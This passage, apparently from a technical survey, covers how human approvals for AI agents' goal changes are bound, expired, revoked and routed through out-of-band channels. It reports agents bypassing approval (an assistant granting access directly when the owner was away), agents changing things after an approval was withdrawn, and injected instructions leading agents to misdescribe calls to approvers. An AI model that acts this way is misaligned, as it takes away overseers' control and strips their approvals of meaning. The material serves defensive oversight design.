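1. It computes the digest of the stored record again and checks the signature with the approver's public key. The key must come from its own list of approvers and never from the agent. If the signature doesn't fit, it refuses the change.
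2. If the agent has submitted the change again, it computes the digest of that version too and refuses any mismatch.
3. It confirms that the approver has authority over this task, and that the task and the requesting agent are the ones in the record.
4. It compares the old goal, the policy version and the state of the affected systems with their current values. If any of them has changed, it asks for a new approval.
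5. It refuses the change if the grant has expired or if someone has already used the nonce.
6. In one indivisible step, it marks the nonce as used and installs the new goal from the stored record.

Steps 4 to 6 have to happen as a unit, because otherwise a system could change between the check and the installation. Zhu and Wang list this as an assumption of their safety proof. Running the steps as a unit is easier for the goal record, which the enforcement layer controls, than for an outside system such as a traffic router.

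In the payments example, if the agent asks at 10:26 to apply a version that ends when "production responds", the change fails at step 2 because the version's digest differs from the one the engineer signed. If the proposal is intact but another team has just moved the production traffic, the proposal goes back to the engineer at step 4, because she accepted it under conditions that no longer hold.

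*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) places exact binding at the conservative end of the possible designs, since changing a single byte forces a new authorisation. In an exercise in the UT Austin slides, an agent is ready to publish grades for 120 students when one score changes after approval. An approval tied to the digest of the score file no longer counts, so a person has to look again. That seems right for grades, but it would be impractical for an agent's plan, which may change every few minutes. Exact binding is therefore best kept for the goal record. The rules from the previous section can let ordinary subgoals through without a person, so only the remaining changes would need a new approval.

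### Shared keys and digital signatures

A hash-based message authentication code (HMAC) is a short value computed from a message and a secret key. It takes less computation than a digital signature, but checking it requires the same secret key, so anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one. With a digital signature, the approver signs with a private key and others check the signature with a public key. An auditor can therefore check approvals without being able to create them.

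Either method can stop an agent that has no access to the secret key, but they differ as evidence if the engineer later denies allowing the traffic change. An HMAC can't prove that she allowed it, because the company's own enforcement layer could have produced the code. A valid signature shows that her key signed that record. Kodathala and colleagues confirmed the difference in a formal model of their system. When they replaced the signature with a shared-key code, the approval was still tied to one effect and worked only once, but an outsider could no longer verify who had given it.

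An operator who doesn't need outside verification could also keep approvals as plain entries in the enforcement layer's database, as long as the agent can't write to it. The short record in the UT Austin slides works this way. Zhu and Wang's prototype links its records by hashes so later tampering can be detected, but it doesn't use public keys to prove who issued each record.

### The Approval Token

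Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, a working draft, describes an HMAC design for coding agents called the Approval Token. It binds seven fields:

token = HMAC_k(principal, agent, session, tool, SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry)

The principal is the person who gave the approval, k is the secret key, and the scope is the permission they granted, which may be one exact command or a pattern, such as every command that begins with "npm run test". Before each tool call, a separate program recomputes the code from the details of the call and searches for a matching token that is still valid. If it finds none, it refuses the call. The token has no nonce, so it allows any number of matching calls until it expires.

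Approving a pattern of commands weakens the binding, because the person approves it before any exact command exists and the token can bind only the pattern's text. The token limits which agent may use the permission, in which session and for how long, but it doesn't narrow the range of commands the pattern allows. A goal change can avoid this weakness because the complete new record can exist before the approver sees it.

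Wang replayed 118 recorded runs of Claude Code through this check. In one scenario, an agent other than the approved one made the call in 18 of 19 runs, and the token would have stopped all 18. It would also have stopped all 20 runs in which a call came from a different session, although Wang had to make up the earlier session's identity. Six live runs gave the same results.

The token did little when every field matched but the approved command had wider consequences than expected. The token is a code computed from the command's text, so it can't detect the command's effects elsewhere. In one such scenario, all 20 failures remained, and in another, the number fell from nine of 20 to eight.

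The prototype's tokens came from preset permissions, and Wang has not tested having a person approve a call live. The agent's user account also owns the file that holds the key, so a real deployment would need a stronger barrier, such as a separate account or a hardware key.

The seven fields would not be enough for a goal change because they omit the old goal, the finishing condition, the policy version and the system state. An agent in the right session could present a valid token after the facts behind the decision had changed.

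### Binding an approval to an exact effect

Kodathala and colleagues studied a fuller design, Agent Step-Up (ASU). It covers single tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment. A gateway on a separate machine puts the call into canonical form, displays it on the user's phone and asks the phone to sign. The phone uses a passkey, a private key stored on the device. What it signs is

c = H(C(tag, digest of the call, approval identifier, nonce, grant digest))

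The tag names the type of message. The grant digest is empty unless the user has also agreed to similar future calls. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway refuses if the digest differs. Otherwise it runs the call it stored earlier, not whatever the agent now sends. Kodathala and colleagues mainly contribute the testing. They don't claim that binding approvals to a digest is new, since Microsoft's toolkit and an earlier protocol called SUDP already do this.

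They first modelled the design in Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols over an unlimited number of sessions and returns either a proof or an attack. It gave the expected verdict on all 53 lemmas, the individual statements to be checked. Some of these verdicts were meant to be failures, because the researchers included weaker designs and versions of ASU with an assumption removed. Under the full set of assumptions, Tamarin proved that a call runs only if the person approved that call beforehand. The proof rests on three hypotheses:

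- The person decides from the trusted part of the display and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the holder of the device can register the first passkey for an account.
- The page that asks for the signature shows the same call that the phone is about to sign.

When the researchers dropped any one of them, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first, the person may rely on the agent's explanation. The phone then still signs the digest of the real call and every cryptographic check succeeds, but the person has approved something they did not mean to.

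The researchers then ran 27,108 scripted trials comparing nine approval designs, with simulated approvers who varied in how careful they were. One approver read the main fields and sometimes missed a difference. With that approver, four kinds of attack that begin after approval, including swapping the call and reusing an old approval, always succeeded against an approval tied only to a session and never succeeded against ASU. This is expected, because a gateway that runs only the stored call prevents the agent from swapping in a different one.

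Another experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. It paired user tasks with attacks in 609 combinations, and the agent misdescribed what it was doing. The researchers also had 15 language models from nine vendors act as approvers and judge 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests.

| Result | Agent's description shown | Actual call shown |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, with an approver who compares the display with the task | 54% | 3% |
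| The same, with an approver who trusts the agent's text | 54% | 54% |
| Attacks that the language models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the language models refused | 0% | 16% |

The gateway tied each approval to the exact call in both columns, so the first row shows that this achieves little when the agent writes what the approver reads. In the second row, the approver saw the actual call, along with the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box cut the success rate to 5%. The language models did about equally well with and without the box.

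Most refusals of harmless requests happened because the researchers had used placeholder text for the message bodies in the tests. The placeholder was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate would be about 2%.

Other results were less favourable to the design. Asking for approval on a phone gave no measurable benefit over asking on a trusted display on the agent's own machine, but none of the experiments compromised that display. Attacks that sent many requests in a row still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with limits in place. In one scenario, a simulated approver who accepted 30% of requests unread let through 70% of attacks when given the option to allow similar calls in future, and 30% without it.

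No people took part, so the study doesn't show how often a real approver would notice a problem. Each scripted scenario used one technique, and a more flexible attacker might do better. Although the mechanism is similar, the results also apply less directly to goal changes. The approvers in these tests could compare each call with the user's original request and treat a mismatch as the sign of an attack, but a goal change by definition departs from that request. The engineer who reads "redirect production traffic" can't reject it merely because she didn't ask for it at 09:00. She has to judge whether it is a good idea now.

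### What a matching digest cannot establish

A digest ties an approval to the exact wording of a goal, even if that wording is unclear. For example, "A colleague reviews the repair" doesn't specify which colleague or what counts as a review, so the agent and the engineer can interpret it differently even when every check succeeds.

A signature also doesn't prove that the approver understood the record. A passkey device signs the value it receives without displaying it. Kodathala and colleagues therefore separate the claim that the person's device signed a certain digest from the claim that the person saw the matching call. The second claim depends on the display showing the call accurately, and even an accurate display doesn't prove that the person read it carefully.

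The UT Austin slides raise a more basic objection, that an approval should bind one exact effect in one exact state and "never a goal". In their example, an agent told to "fix grades and notify everyone" has to discover the students, grades and recipients as it works. If approving that goal meant approving every reasonable way to carry it out, the agent would have far more authority than anyone had considered.

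The objection holds for approvals that release effects directly. A grant for a goal change doesn't do that, because each later effect still needs its own check. But the objection also holds for a vague effect limit. If the engineer's record allowed one redirection of production traffic without naming the version to receive it, the agent would choose the version, and the digest would match whichever one it chose.

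## Why approvals expire and can be used only once

The grant that the engineer signed at 10:25 expires at 10:35, so the enforcement layer can use it to install the new goal only until then. The expiry doesn't limit how long the goal governs the agent. If the layer installs the goal at 10:26, the agent can still be working on it at 11:00. The only limit in the engineer's record is the finishing condition, so if no test payment ever goes through, the agent keeps its permission to redirect production traffic indefinitely.

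A new goal therefore needs its own end date, or a condition for returning to the old goal. Zhu and Wang list time limits among the terms of their root contract. If the goal record includes them too, the engineer's signature covers them. The record might state that the 09:00 goal returns at 12:00 if no test payment has gone through. An automatic return is safe here because the 09:00 goal permits less than the new one. If the old goal permitted more, its return would widen the agent's authority, perhaps while nobody was watching, so the task should stop until the engineer decides. If the agent has redirected production traffic by noon, someone has to move it back separately, because neither option does that.

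### Choosing how long a grant lasts

An approver accepts a change on the basis of certain facts, and those facts may change before the software applies it. Let λ be the average number of relevant changes per hour, and let w be the time in hours between reading the facts and applying the goal. If the changes happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one has happened in the meantime is

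1 − e^(−λw)

The table assumes two changes an hour.

| Time between reading the facts and applying the goal | Chance that a fact has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 28% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 8 hours | nearly 100% |

An approval's time limit should start when the software reads the facts, which may be some time before the approver answers. If the engineer's screen showed the traffic route as of 10:20, the information would be 15 minutes old at 10:35, and there would be a 39% chance that the route had changed. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a limit of 18 seconds, less time than she needs to read the proposal.

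Expiry reduces the number of stale approvals but can't replace a check of the current state just before the change. That check covers only recorded facts. An engineer may have approved a change because customers were complaining, and the record may have no field for that reason. Expiry limits how long an approval can outlast such unrecorded reasons and how long a forgotten approval remains usable.

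*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how quickly approvals become outdated in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as they run, such as a sensor network and a job scheduler. Automated checkers gave the approvals, so the results reflect changing conditions, not human judgement. The study kept each proposed action fixed and tested whether it would still be acceptable later in the recorded run. After eight simulator steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the initially correct approvals were no longer correct.

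An approval's age alone did not explain the differences. Shraga and colleagues also counted every change of verdict, including changes from unacceptable to acceptable. In two of the systems, the verdict had changed in about 48% of cases after a single step, and that share barely changed afterward. In another, it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. A single deadline for all approvals would suit these systems badly. In the one system where the researchers measured the effect on reward, a fixed deadline lowered the average from −960 to −1,200.

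Their alternative estimates a separate lifetime for each approval by dividing the distance to a limit by the recent rate of change. Suppose an action is acceptable while a network loses at most 10% of its packets. If the loss is now 6% and has been changing by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts about four steps. This method reduced the share of stale approvals to between 0% and 1.8%, and the reward in the system above stayed at −960. It is a rule of thumb, since a sudden jump can make an approval stale earlier than estimated, and it needs a quantity with a measurable margin. Goal changes often depend on facts that have no such margin, such as whether a colleague has reviewed the repair. The approval window should still depend on how fast the relevant facts change. Ten minutes may be reasonable for a traffic route, while an approval to reword a report could last all day.

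An approval also can't expire too quickly, because the software needs time to use it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, ran 16 workers at once on a desktop computer, each with a short-lived permission to write to a different target. Almost none finished when the permission lasted 100 milliseconds, because the median delay between receiving a permission and using it was 342 milliseconds. About 99% finished when it lasted one second, and all finished when it lasted ten seconds.

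In the opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky prefers a five-minute permission for one narrow action to one that lasts for a whole login session. In his example, an employee approves a purchase, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different destination. The five-minute limit wouldn't stop the agent from making the changed purchase, but tying the approval to the exact order would.

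### Claiming a grant before using it

A grant could do harm if it worked twice within its ten minutes. If the engineer restores the 09:00 goal at 10:30, a second use of the grant at 10:32 would bring back the goal she has just withdrawn. The enforcement layer prevents this with the nonce in the signed record:

1. It stores the nonce as unused when it sends the request to the engineer.
2. Before applying the change, the layer claims the nonce, which means that it switches the status to "used" only if the status is still "unused".
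3. If the claim succeeds, the layer applies the change. Every later claim on that nonce fails.
4. If the software crashes after the claim, the nonce stays used.

The claim has to be atomic, meaning that no other request can act between reading the status and changing it. Otherwise two copies of a request could both read "unused" and both go ahead.

When the layer claims the nonce and installs the goal in one transaction, a crash leaves either both steps done or neither. If the change takes place in another system and the layer claims the nonce first, a crash can leave the nonce used and the change not made, so the engineer has to approve again. Making the change first is worse, because a crash before the claim would leave a working grant for a change that has already happened.

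The old goal's revision number would also block the replay at 10:32, as long as the layer checks it in the same step. The nonce is still a useful second barrier because, as Santos-Grueiro notes, it prevents a second use even if a resource returns to an earlier version number, which could happen when someone restores a backup.

### A new token from the same confirmation

Marking a token as used doesn't prevent a repeated action if the software can issue another token from the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The software issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. If the software has recorded only that the first token was used, it may issue a second one for the same confirmation. The user then pays twice,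 even though each token was used only once.

Agents often make such requests when they can't tell what happened. Xu and colleagues ran agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions and gave them an uncertain result each time. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of the 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Because the researchers staged the uncertainty in every run, these figures don't measure how often agents repeat requests in ordinary work.

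A control that tracked only token identifiers rejected the old token every time but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. SUDP, one of the earlier protocols that tie an approval to an exact action, did the same.

The remedy, called CapLease, keeps one durable record for each combination of action and confirmation. The record limits how many times the action may happen, usually to once. When the agent asks again, the software finds the existing record and creates no new allowance. An agent that hands work to another agent must give up part of its own allowance, so the two can't both use that part. CapLease blocked every duplicate in the tests. A version that kept the same records on a server and sent the agent only a reference to them did too, so the protection comes from the record rather than the token's format.

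Limiting an approval to one use depends on three conditions. The software must recognise when two differently worded requests ask for the same action. It missed 0.9% of 324 equivalent pairs with rules written for each tool, and 13.9% without those rules. A confirmation must also keep the same identifier when a phone resends it, because otherwise one decision looks like two. Finally, nobody may roll the records back to an earlier state.

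The engineer's grant avoids part of this problem because her signature covers the nonce, so a new nonce would need a new signature. But the goal she approved also allows one redirection of production traffic. If the enforcement layer issues a token for that redirection, it has to record the allowance against the approved goal. If the record were tied only to the token, the agent could get a second redirection by requesting another token.

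### Retrying after a lost response

Suppose the colleague finishes the review at 10:50 and the agent asks the router to redirect the traffic at 10:51. The router does so, but its reply never arrives. The agent can't tell whether the traffic has moved, and its goal permits only one redirection. Refusing to allow a retry could leave customers unable to pay if the request never reached the router, but a new request could redirect traffic a second time after another team has changed the route.

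CapLease handles this by moving each allowance through three states. It is "issued" when the software creates it, "prepared" once the software has admitted the action, and "committed" when a receipt arrives. The software attaches an idempotency key to the request, a label that stays the same on every retry, and resends the request if no receipt arrives. A router that has already acted on a request with that key returns the earlier result and doesn't redirect the traffic again. The retry therefore completes the redirection the engineer approved and doesn't count as a second one.

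This works only if the receiving service stores the keys. Xu and colleagues deliberately crashed and restarted their software 12,000 times and found no duplicate effects with such a service, but duplicates did occur with a service that ignored the keys. If the router ignores keys, the enforcement layer should read the current route before acting. If the route doesn't show whether the request went through, the engineer has to decide.

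### Two requests at the same time

When two requests use the same grant, the atomic claim allows only one. Two different grants that rest on the same facts are harder to handle. In tests by Santos-Grueiro, five models each bundled two changes to a support ticket, and an approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which neither approval covered. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, still made the second change in all five runs, whereas a check at the time of the write blocked it each time.

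If the engineer and a colleague each approve an amendment to the 09:00 goal, installing the first changes the goal that the other approver reviewed. The layer must then refuse the second amendment and show it again next to the new goal. A longer validity window wouldn't help. When 16 workers tried to write to the same target, only one in 16 succeeded, whether the window was one second or ten, because the first write made the other permissions out of date.

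### Comparing the approved change with the actual one

A grant can be current and unused, and the action can still change more than the person approved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, address this with a system called EffectMatch. In their main example, an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and nothing else:

1. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan and one execution. If someone has blocked the vendor since the approval, the state no longer matches and EffectMatch refuses.
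2. It claims that execution. A crash after this point leaves the approval used.
3. It checks that it can either observe or block every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it can't classify a route, it stops.
4. It runs the command in a database transaction that it holds open. The command reports success, but an automatic rule in the database has also inserted a notification.
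5. It compares the two approved and actual lists of changes, finds the extra notification and undoes both changes.
6. It saves the rejection. Later processes read it before they start any work that depends on the payment, even if the first process has ended.

EffectMatch classifies each result as exact, diverged or indeterminate. A result is indeterminate when EffectMatch couldn't establish everything that changed. Only an exact result allows dependent work to continue.

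The largest experiment used 206 public tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, each run three times per condition. The researchers sometimes left out a write or repeated one. They compared EffectMatch with running the tools directly and with a workflow that discards its changes whenever a tool reports an error.

| Result, out of 618 runs | Direct | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
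| Correct results saved when nothing was wrong | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved after a missing write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after a repeated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

In these tasks, the approved result was the saved outcome of an earlier clean run. A smaller experiment with 12 of the tasks is closer to real approval. The researchers worked out the correct result in advance from the request and the business rules, then introduced four kinds of fault. The result was wrong in 39 of the 48 combinations of task and fault. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three runs and saved every clean result. Without the comparison, it saved all 117 wrong results across the three runs. Without the check that ties an approval to one execution, it accepted 36 approvals that belonged to a different execution. The business results in those cases were correct.

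The researchers planted the faults themselves, and no person approved anything during the runs. Someone also has to state the exact result in advance, which is feasible for an invoice but much harder for a research task. EffectMatch can compare only the changes it can observe. If a remote service can't hold a change for inspection, EffectMatch finds a mismatch only after the change has been made, and can only stop later steps. Recovery is also incomplete. In 90 runs, the process ended after saving a correct result but before recording the decision, and dependent work stayed blocked until someone could reconcile the two. EffectMatch added a median of about one millisecond per task.

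Installing a new goal is an easy case for this method because the enforcement layer writes the goal record itself and can compare the record's digest with the one the engineer signed. The traffic redirection is harder. If the router also shuts down the old version of the service, the layer can prevent that only if the router can prepare a change without making it live.

### Withdrawing an approval

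Suppose the engineer learns that customers can pay again and wants to withdraw her approval. If the layer hasn't installed the new goal yet, cancelling the grant is enough. Otherwise she has to restore the old goal, and any effects the agent has already caused remain. In CapLease, withdrawals and the starts of actions go through the same record, which puts them in order. The software completes an action that started before the withdrawal and blocks any that would start after it.

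Agents can't be relied on to notice that an approval has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often the agents completed the task with an unauthorised change when nothing outside them checked the approval.

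| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. With no signal, an agent sometimes could not discover the change, so the results in the first column are partly due to the design. The notices worked very well for the three strongest models, but a status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. Even a well-informed agent can miss a withdrawal that arrives after it last checks, so the service that makes the change still has to check for one.

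That is difficult when one service holds the approvals and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro lets the approval service issue a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change. The reservation stays valid even if the owner then withdraws the approval. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the change can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. With a 60-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, the engineer may have to wait 62 seconds to be sure her withdrawal has taken effect. Anything faster requires the two services to coordinate each change.

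The check must also find a single approval that meets every requirement. Suppose the engineer approves a change at 10:25, another team moves the traffic, and she approves the change again at 10:32 for the new route, then withdraws the second approval. A faulty checker might test separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval matches the current route. The 10:25 approval would pass the first test and the 10:32 approval the second, even though no live approval covers the change under the current route.

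An approval can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. Zhu and Wang's checker requires reauthorisation after any policy change, even one that makes the policy more permissive. That causes some unnecessary stops, but the software never has to determine whether a new policy is stricter than the old one.

### When a standing grant is defensible

A standing grant covers a class of future changes, so the approver answers once instead of many times. According to AWS's guidance for its cloud users, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, this moves human judgement to the time of granting. The approver has to decide about changes she hasn't seen, which may happen under conditions that don't exist yet. If relevant facts change twice an hour, some of the facts behind a grant that lasts a working day will almost certainly change before it expires.

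Reusable approvals can have serious consequences, as Kodathala and colleagues found when they let a careless simulated approver allow similar calls in future. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 security flaws that vendors have since fixed. In three of them, the product had stored a reusable approval without recording the command's arguments, its working directory or the machine it was meant for.

A standing grant is defensible if the approver's reasons don't depend on facts that can change, or if software can check those facts at every use. Santos-Grueiro accepts an "Allow Always" rule if the approval service derives a separate permission for each exact action, from a recorded scope that covers the action's complete input. AWS advises against unrestricted grants for a whole type of operation, and recommends excluding riskier operations or asking for confirmation again at set intervals. Limiting the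 number of uses also helps. CapLease enforced limits of one, two, five and ten uses, and none was exceeded.

| Change to the payments task | Reasonable choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the report by up to an hour | Standing grant for the day, at most three uses | The harm is small and software can check the limit |
| Redirect production traffic to a new version | Single use within ten minutes | The decision depends on the version and the current route |
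| Replace the finishing condition | Single use | Software can't tell whether the new test is as good as the old one |
| Return traffic to the previous version | Standing grant while the task lasts | It restores a known state and may be urgent |

The last row matters when nobody is available to review a request. AWS recommends that a request normally be refused if no reviewer answers in time. Refusing is the right default for a goal change, but during an outage it can leave customers unable to pay. A standing grant to undo its own redirection gives the agent something safe to do while it waits, provided the previous version still works with the current data.

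## Keeping the approval channel out of the agent's reach

The checks on a grant assume that the engineer, not the agent, gave the answer. The easiest place to ask her is the chat window where she gave the agent its task, but an answer there is weak evidence of her approval. Suppose the agent writes at 10:22, "The repair is ready. Shall I finish getting payments working?", and she types "yes". The agent's software then reports to the enforcement layer that the user has approved the new goal. The agent worded the question, which leaves out the production traffic, and decided which proposal her "yes" applies to. If an instruction planted in a support ticket has influenced the agent, it may have influenced both choices.

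An agent that operates the engineer's browser, where she is already signed in, may be able to press the approve button itself. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala points out that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can do that. An agent can also try to bypass approval without being attacked. Vuppala's team was testing an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly.

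### Four things to separate

The remedy is an out-of-band channel, a route to the approver that is separate from the agent's own and that the agent cannot write to or answer. This channel needs its own credentials, delivery, display and storage for the approver's answer.

The agent's credential should only let it propose a change and look up the result. The engineer's private key stays on her device. In Vuppala's design, the agent's connection can only check who has access to a dashboard, and a different service holds the credential for changing that access. The application therefore refuses a direct attempt by the agent to change access, whatever prompted it. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a similar separation in Hypr's AgentPass, a product that keeps the credentials for tools in a gateway and gives the agent short-lived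 tokens. This separation fails if the agent works inside the engineer's own session, because other systems can't distinguish the agent from the engineer.

To keep delivery separate from the agent, the enforcement layer contacts the engineer's device itself, using contact details from its own records. *SC-11 Trusted Path*, a control in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, describes a direct connection between a user and a system's security functions. Only the user or those functions can open it, and untrusted applications can't read or alter the user's answers. The path may be physically or logically isolated, according to the control's text in Cloudaware's *SC-11 Trusted Path*, so it doesn't always need a separate device.

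The other control, SC-37, covers out-of-band channels for delivering items such as credentials. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-37 Mappings* reproduces its guidance, which says that a compromise of the ordinary channel won't affect the out-of-band one. That is true only if the two share no weak point. An agent with access to the engineer's mailbox, for example, can read any request that arrives there. CSF Tools' *SC-37* shows that the control is in none of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An organisation can therefore meet a baseline without an out-of-band channel.

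The separate display is a trusted rendering, meaning the enforcement layer produces it from the actual record of the proposed change. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais recommends taking the critical details on the screen from the same structured description that the software will later enforce. The agent can explain its proposal but can't alter those details.

The enforcement layer then stores the answer where the agent can't write, and acts only on that record. Published sample code doesn't always do this. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, puts the methods for approving a request and the table of past decisions in the same class as the agent, so a fault in the agent's code could affect both the decision and the record of it. The approve button in its sample interface also sends the fixed name "admin" as the approver. This design doesn't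 by itself let a language model approve anything, and developers can add their own checks.

### From the enforcement layer to the phone and back

The table follows the amended payments goal from the agent's proposal at 10:22 to its installation at 10:26.

| Step | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits the new goal | Its credential allows it to propose changes to this task | The layer rejects the proposal |
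| The layer completes the record and chooses an approver | Its own directory gives the engineer authority over this task and lists her device | The layer looks for another authorised approver, or holds the request |
| The layer contacts her phone | The phone and the layer prove their identities to each other | The layer doesn't send the record and tries her other registered device |
| The phone displays the change | The digest of the displayed record matches the one in the request | The phone offers no approve button and reports a fault |
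| She accepts | Her fingerprint or PIN unlocks the key for this one request | The phone signs nothing |
| The phone sends the signed answer straight to the layer | The signature, nonce, expiry and current facts are all in order | The layer discards the answer, and asks her again if the facts have changed |
| The layer installs the goal and informs the agent | The digest of the installed goal matches the approved one | The layer restores the 09:00 goal and alerts her |

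NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets comparable rules for logging in. According to its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, an out-of-band login is invalid unless the user completes it within ten minutes, and the system may accept each secret only once. Changing the registered phone number counts as registering a new device. This matters because an agent that could change the number could send its own approval requests to itself.

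NIST allows the second channel to end on the same device as the first if the device doesn't pass information between them without the user's participation. That separation is hard to guarantee when an agent can read the screen and press buttons on the engineer's laptop, so a phone outside its control is safer. If the method uses a code, she should enter it on the phone, since a code she types into the chat passes through the agent's software.

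### Existing protocols for asking a person

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies a protocol, CIBA, that already covers the middle of this route. It lets a person use a service on one device and prove her identity and give consent on another. The service contacts the identity provider directly, not through the person's browser. In the payments example, the enforcement layer would be the service and the engineer would consent on her phone.

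The enforcement layer has to make the CIBA request itself, because whoever makes the request also writes its message. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires a readable statement of purpose in its version of the protocol. A short statement can't convey a whole goal record, though, so the phone still needs the full record and has to sign its digest. *CIBA Push Device Binding* (Bandyopadhayaya, 2026) proposes a way for CIBA to wake a registered device with a push message. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard, and it expires on 30 January 2027.

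Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a tool's server ask the user a question partway through a task. Model Context Protocol (2025) calls this elicitation and defines two modes. In form mode, the question and answer pass through the client, the program that connects the agent to the server. In URL mode, the user opens a web page, and what they enter there bypasses the client. The hosting company Vercel explains that in the version of 28 July 2026, the choice of mode depends on how sensitive the data is.

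The channel for an approval should depend on whether someone could forge or alter the answer, not on whether the answer is confidential. A "yes" isn't confidential, so on a literal reading it could go through a form, where the agent's own software would carry both the question and the answer. Approval of a goal change should therefore use URL mode or a channel outside MCP.

In URL mode, the client still gives the user the link, so a faulty client could show a different one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that introduced the mode also specifies that it doesn't authorise the client, whose access token stays the same. The separate Agent Client Protocol has a similar mode, in which "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link. An enforcement layer that treated this as approval would install the goal before the engineer had read the page. Agent Client Protocol's rules,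 adapted from MCP, require the client to show the full address and open the page where the agent's language model can't inspect it. These rules help only if the agent can't modify the client.

### When no answer comes

The 09:00 goal stays in force if the engineer doesn't answer, closes the request without choosing, or sends an answer that gets lost. Her phone should show whether the layer has installed the new goal, since otherwise she may believe it has when it hasn't.

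The Agent Client Protocol distinguishes "decline" from "cancel", which means the user dismissed the request without choosing. Neither permits a change. After a refusal, the layer should block the same proposal if it is resubmitted unchanged. After a dismissal or a timeout, it can ask someone else.

A programmer can easily forget to check that an approval arrived. The first example in Cloudflare's guide waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense, then processes it without checking. A later example includes the check and stops with an error if there is no approval. If the waiting function returns nothing after a timeout, as the later example assumes, the first example would process an unapproved expense.

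Cloudflare's sample schedule sends a reminder after four hours and refers the request to a manager after 24 hours. During a payments outage, those intervals would have to be cut to minutes. AWS also recommends setting a review time and an escalation path for when the usual reviewers are unavailable. The next approver should come from the enforcement layer's directory, never from the agent's suggestion. Because the signed record names the approver, the layer has to issue a new request with a new nonce when the approver changes.

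### What each kind of approval proves

| Kind of approval | Evidence that the approver took part | Evidence of what they approved |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Weak, since the agent may be able to answer | Weak, since the agent wrote the question |
| Link in an email | Weak, since anything with access to the mailbox can open it | Depends on the page behind the link |
| Push notification | Moderate, since someone had the phone | Weak if it shows only a summary |
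| Separate review console | Depends on the login and on keeping the agent out of that session | Good if the console shows the full record and stores its digest with the answer |
| Passkey or hardware key that signs the digest | Strong if the key also requires a PIN or fingerprint | Strong for the record, but not for what the screen showed |
| Biometric check | Strong if the capture is trustworthy and live | None on its own |

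A biometric check mainly shows who took part. Gervais separates several claims that products often combine. A match shows that a sample resembles the engineer's enrolled face, while liveness detection is evidence that the sample came from a living person at that moment. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, also tests for "user presence", typically with just a touch on the device. None of these results shows that the engineer agreed to redirect production traffic.

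NIST makes part of the same distinction by requiring a deliberate act, such as tapping a button, to show that the person meant to log in. Without it, a phone's camera might capture a face while its owner is doing something else. But meaning to log in isn't the same as approving a particular change. NIST also allows biometrics only together with a physical device, limits false matches to one in 10,000, rules out voice recognition, and requires an alternative for people who can't or won't use biometrics. Gervais adds that the alternative needs controls suited to the same action, since an easy fallback would undo the protection.

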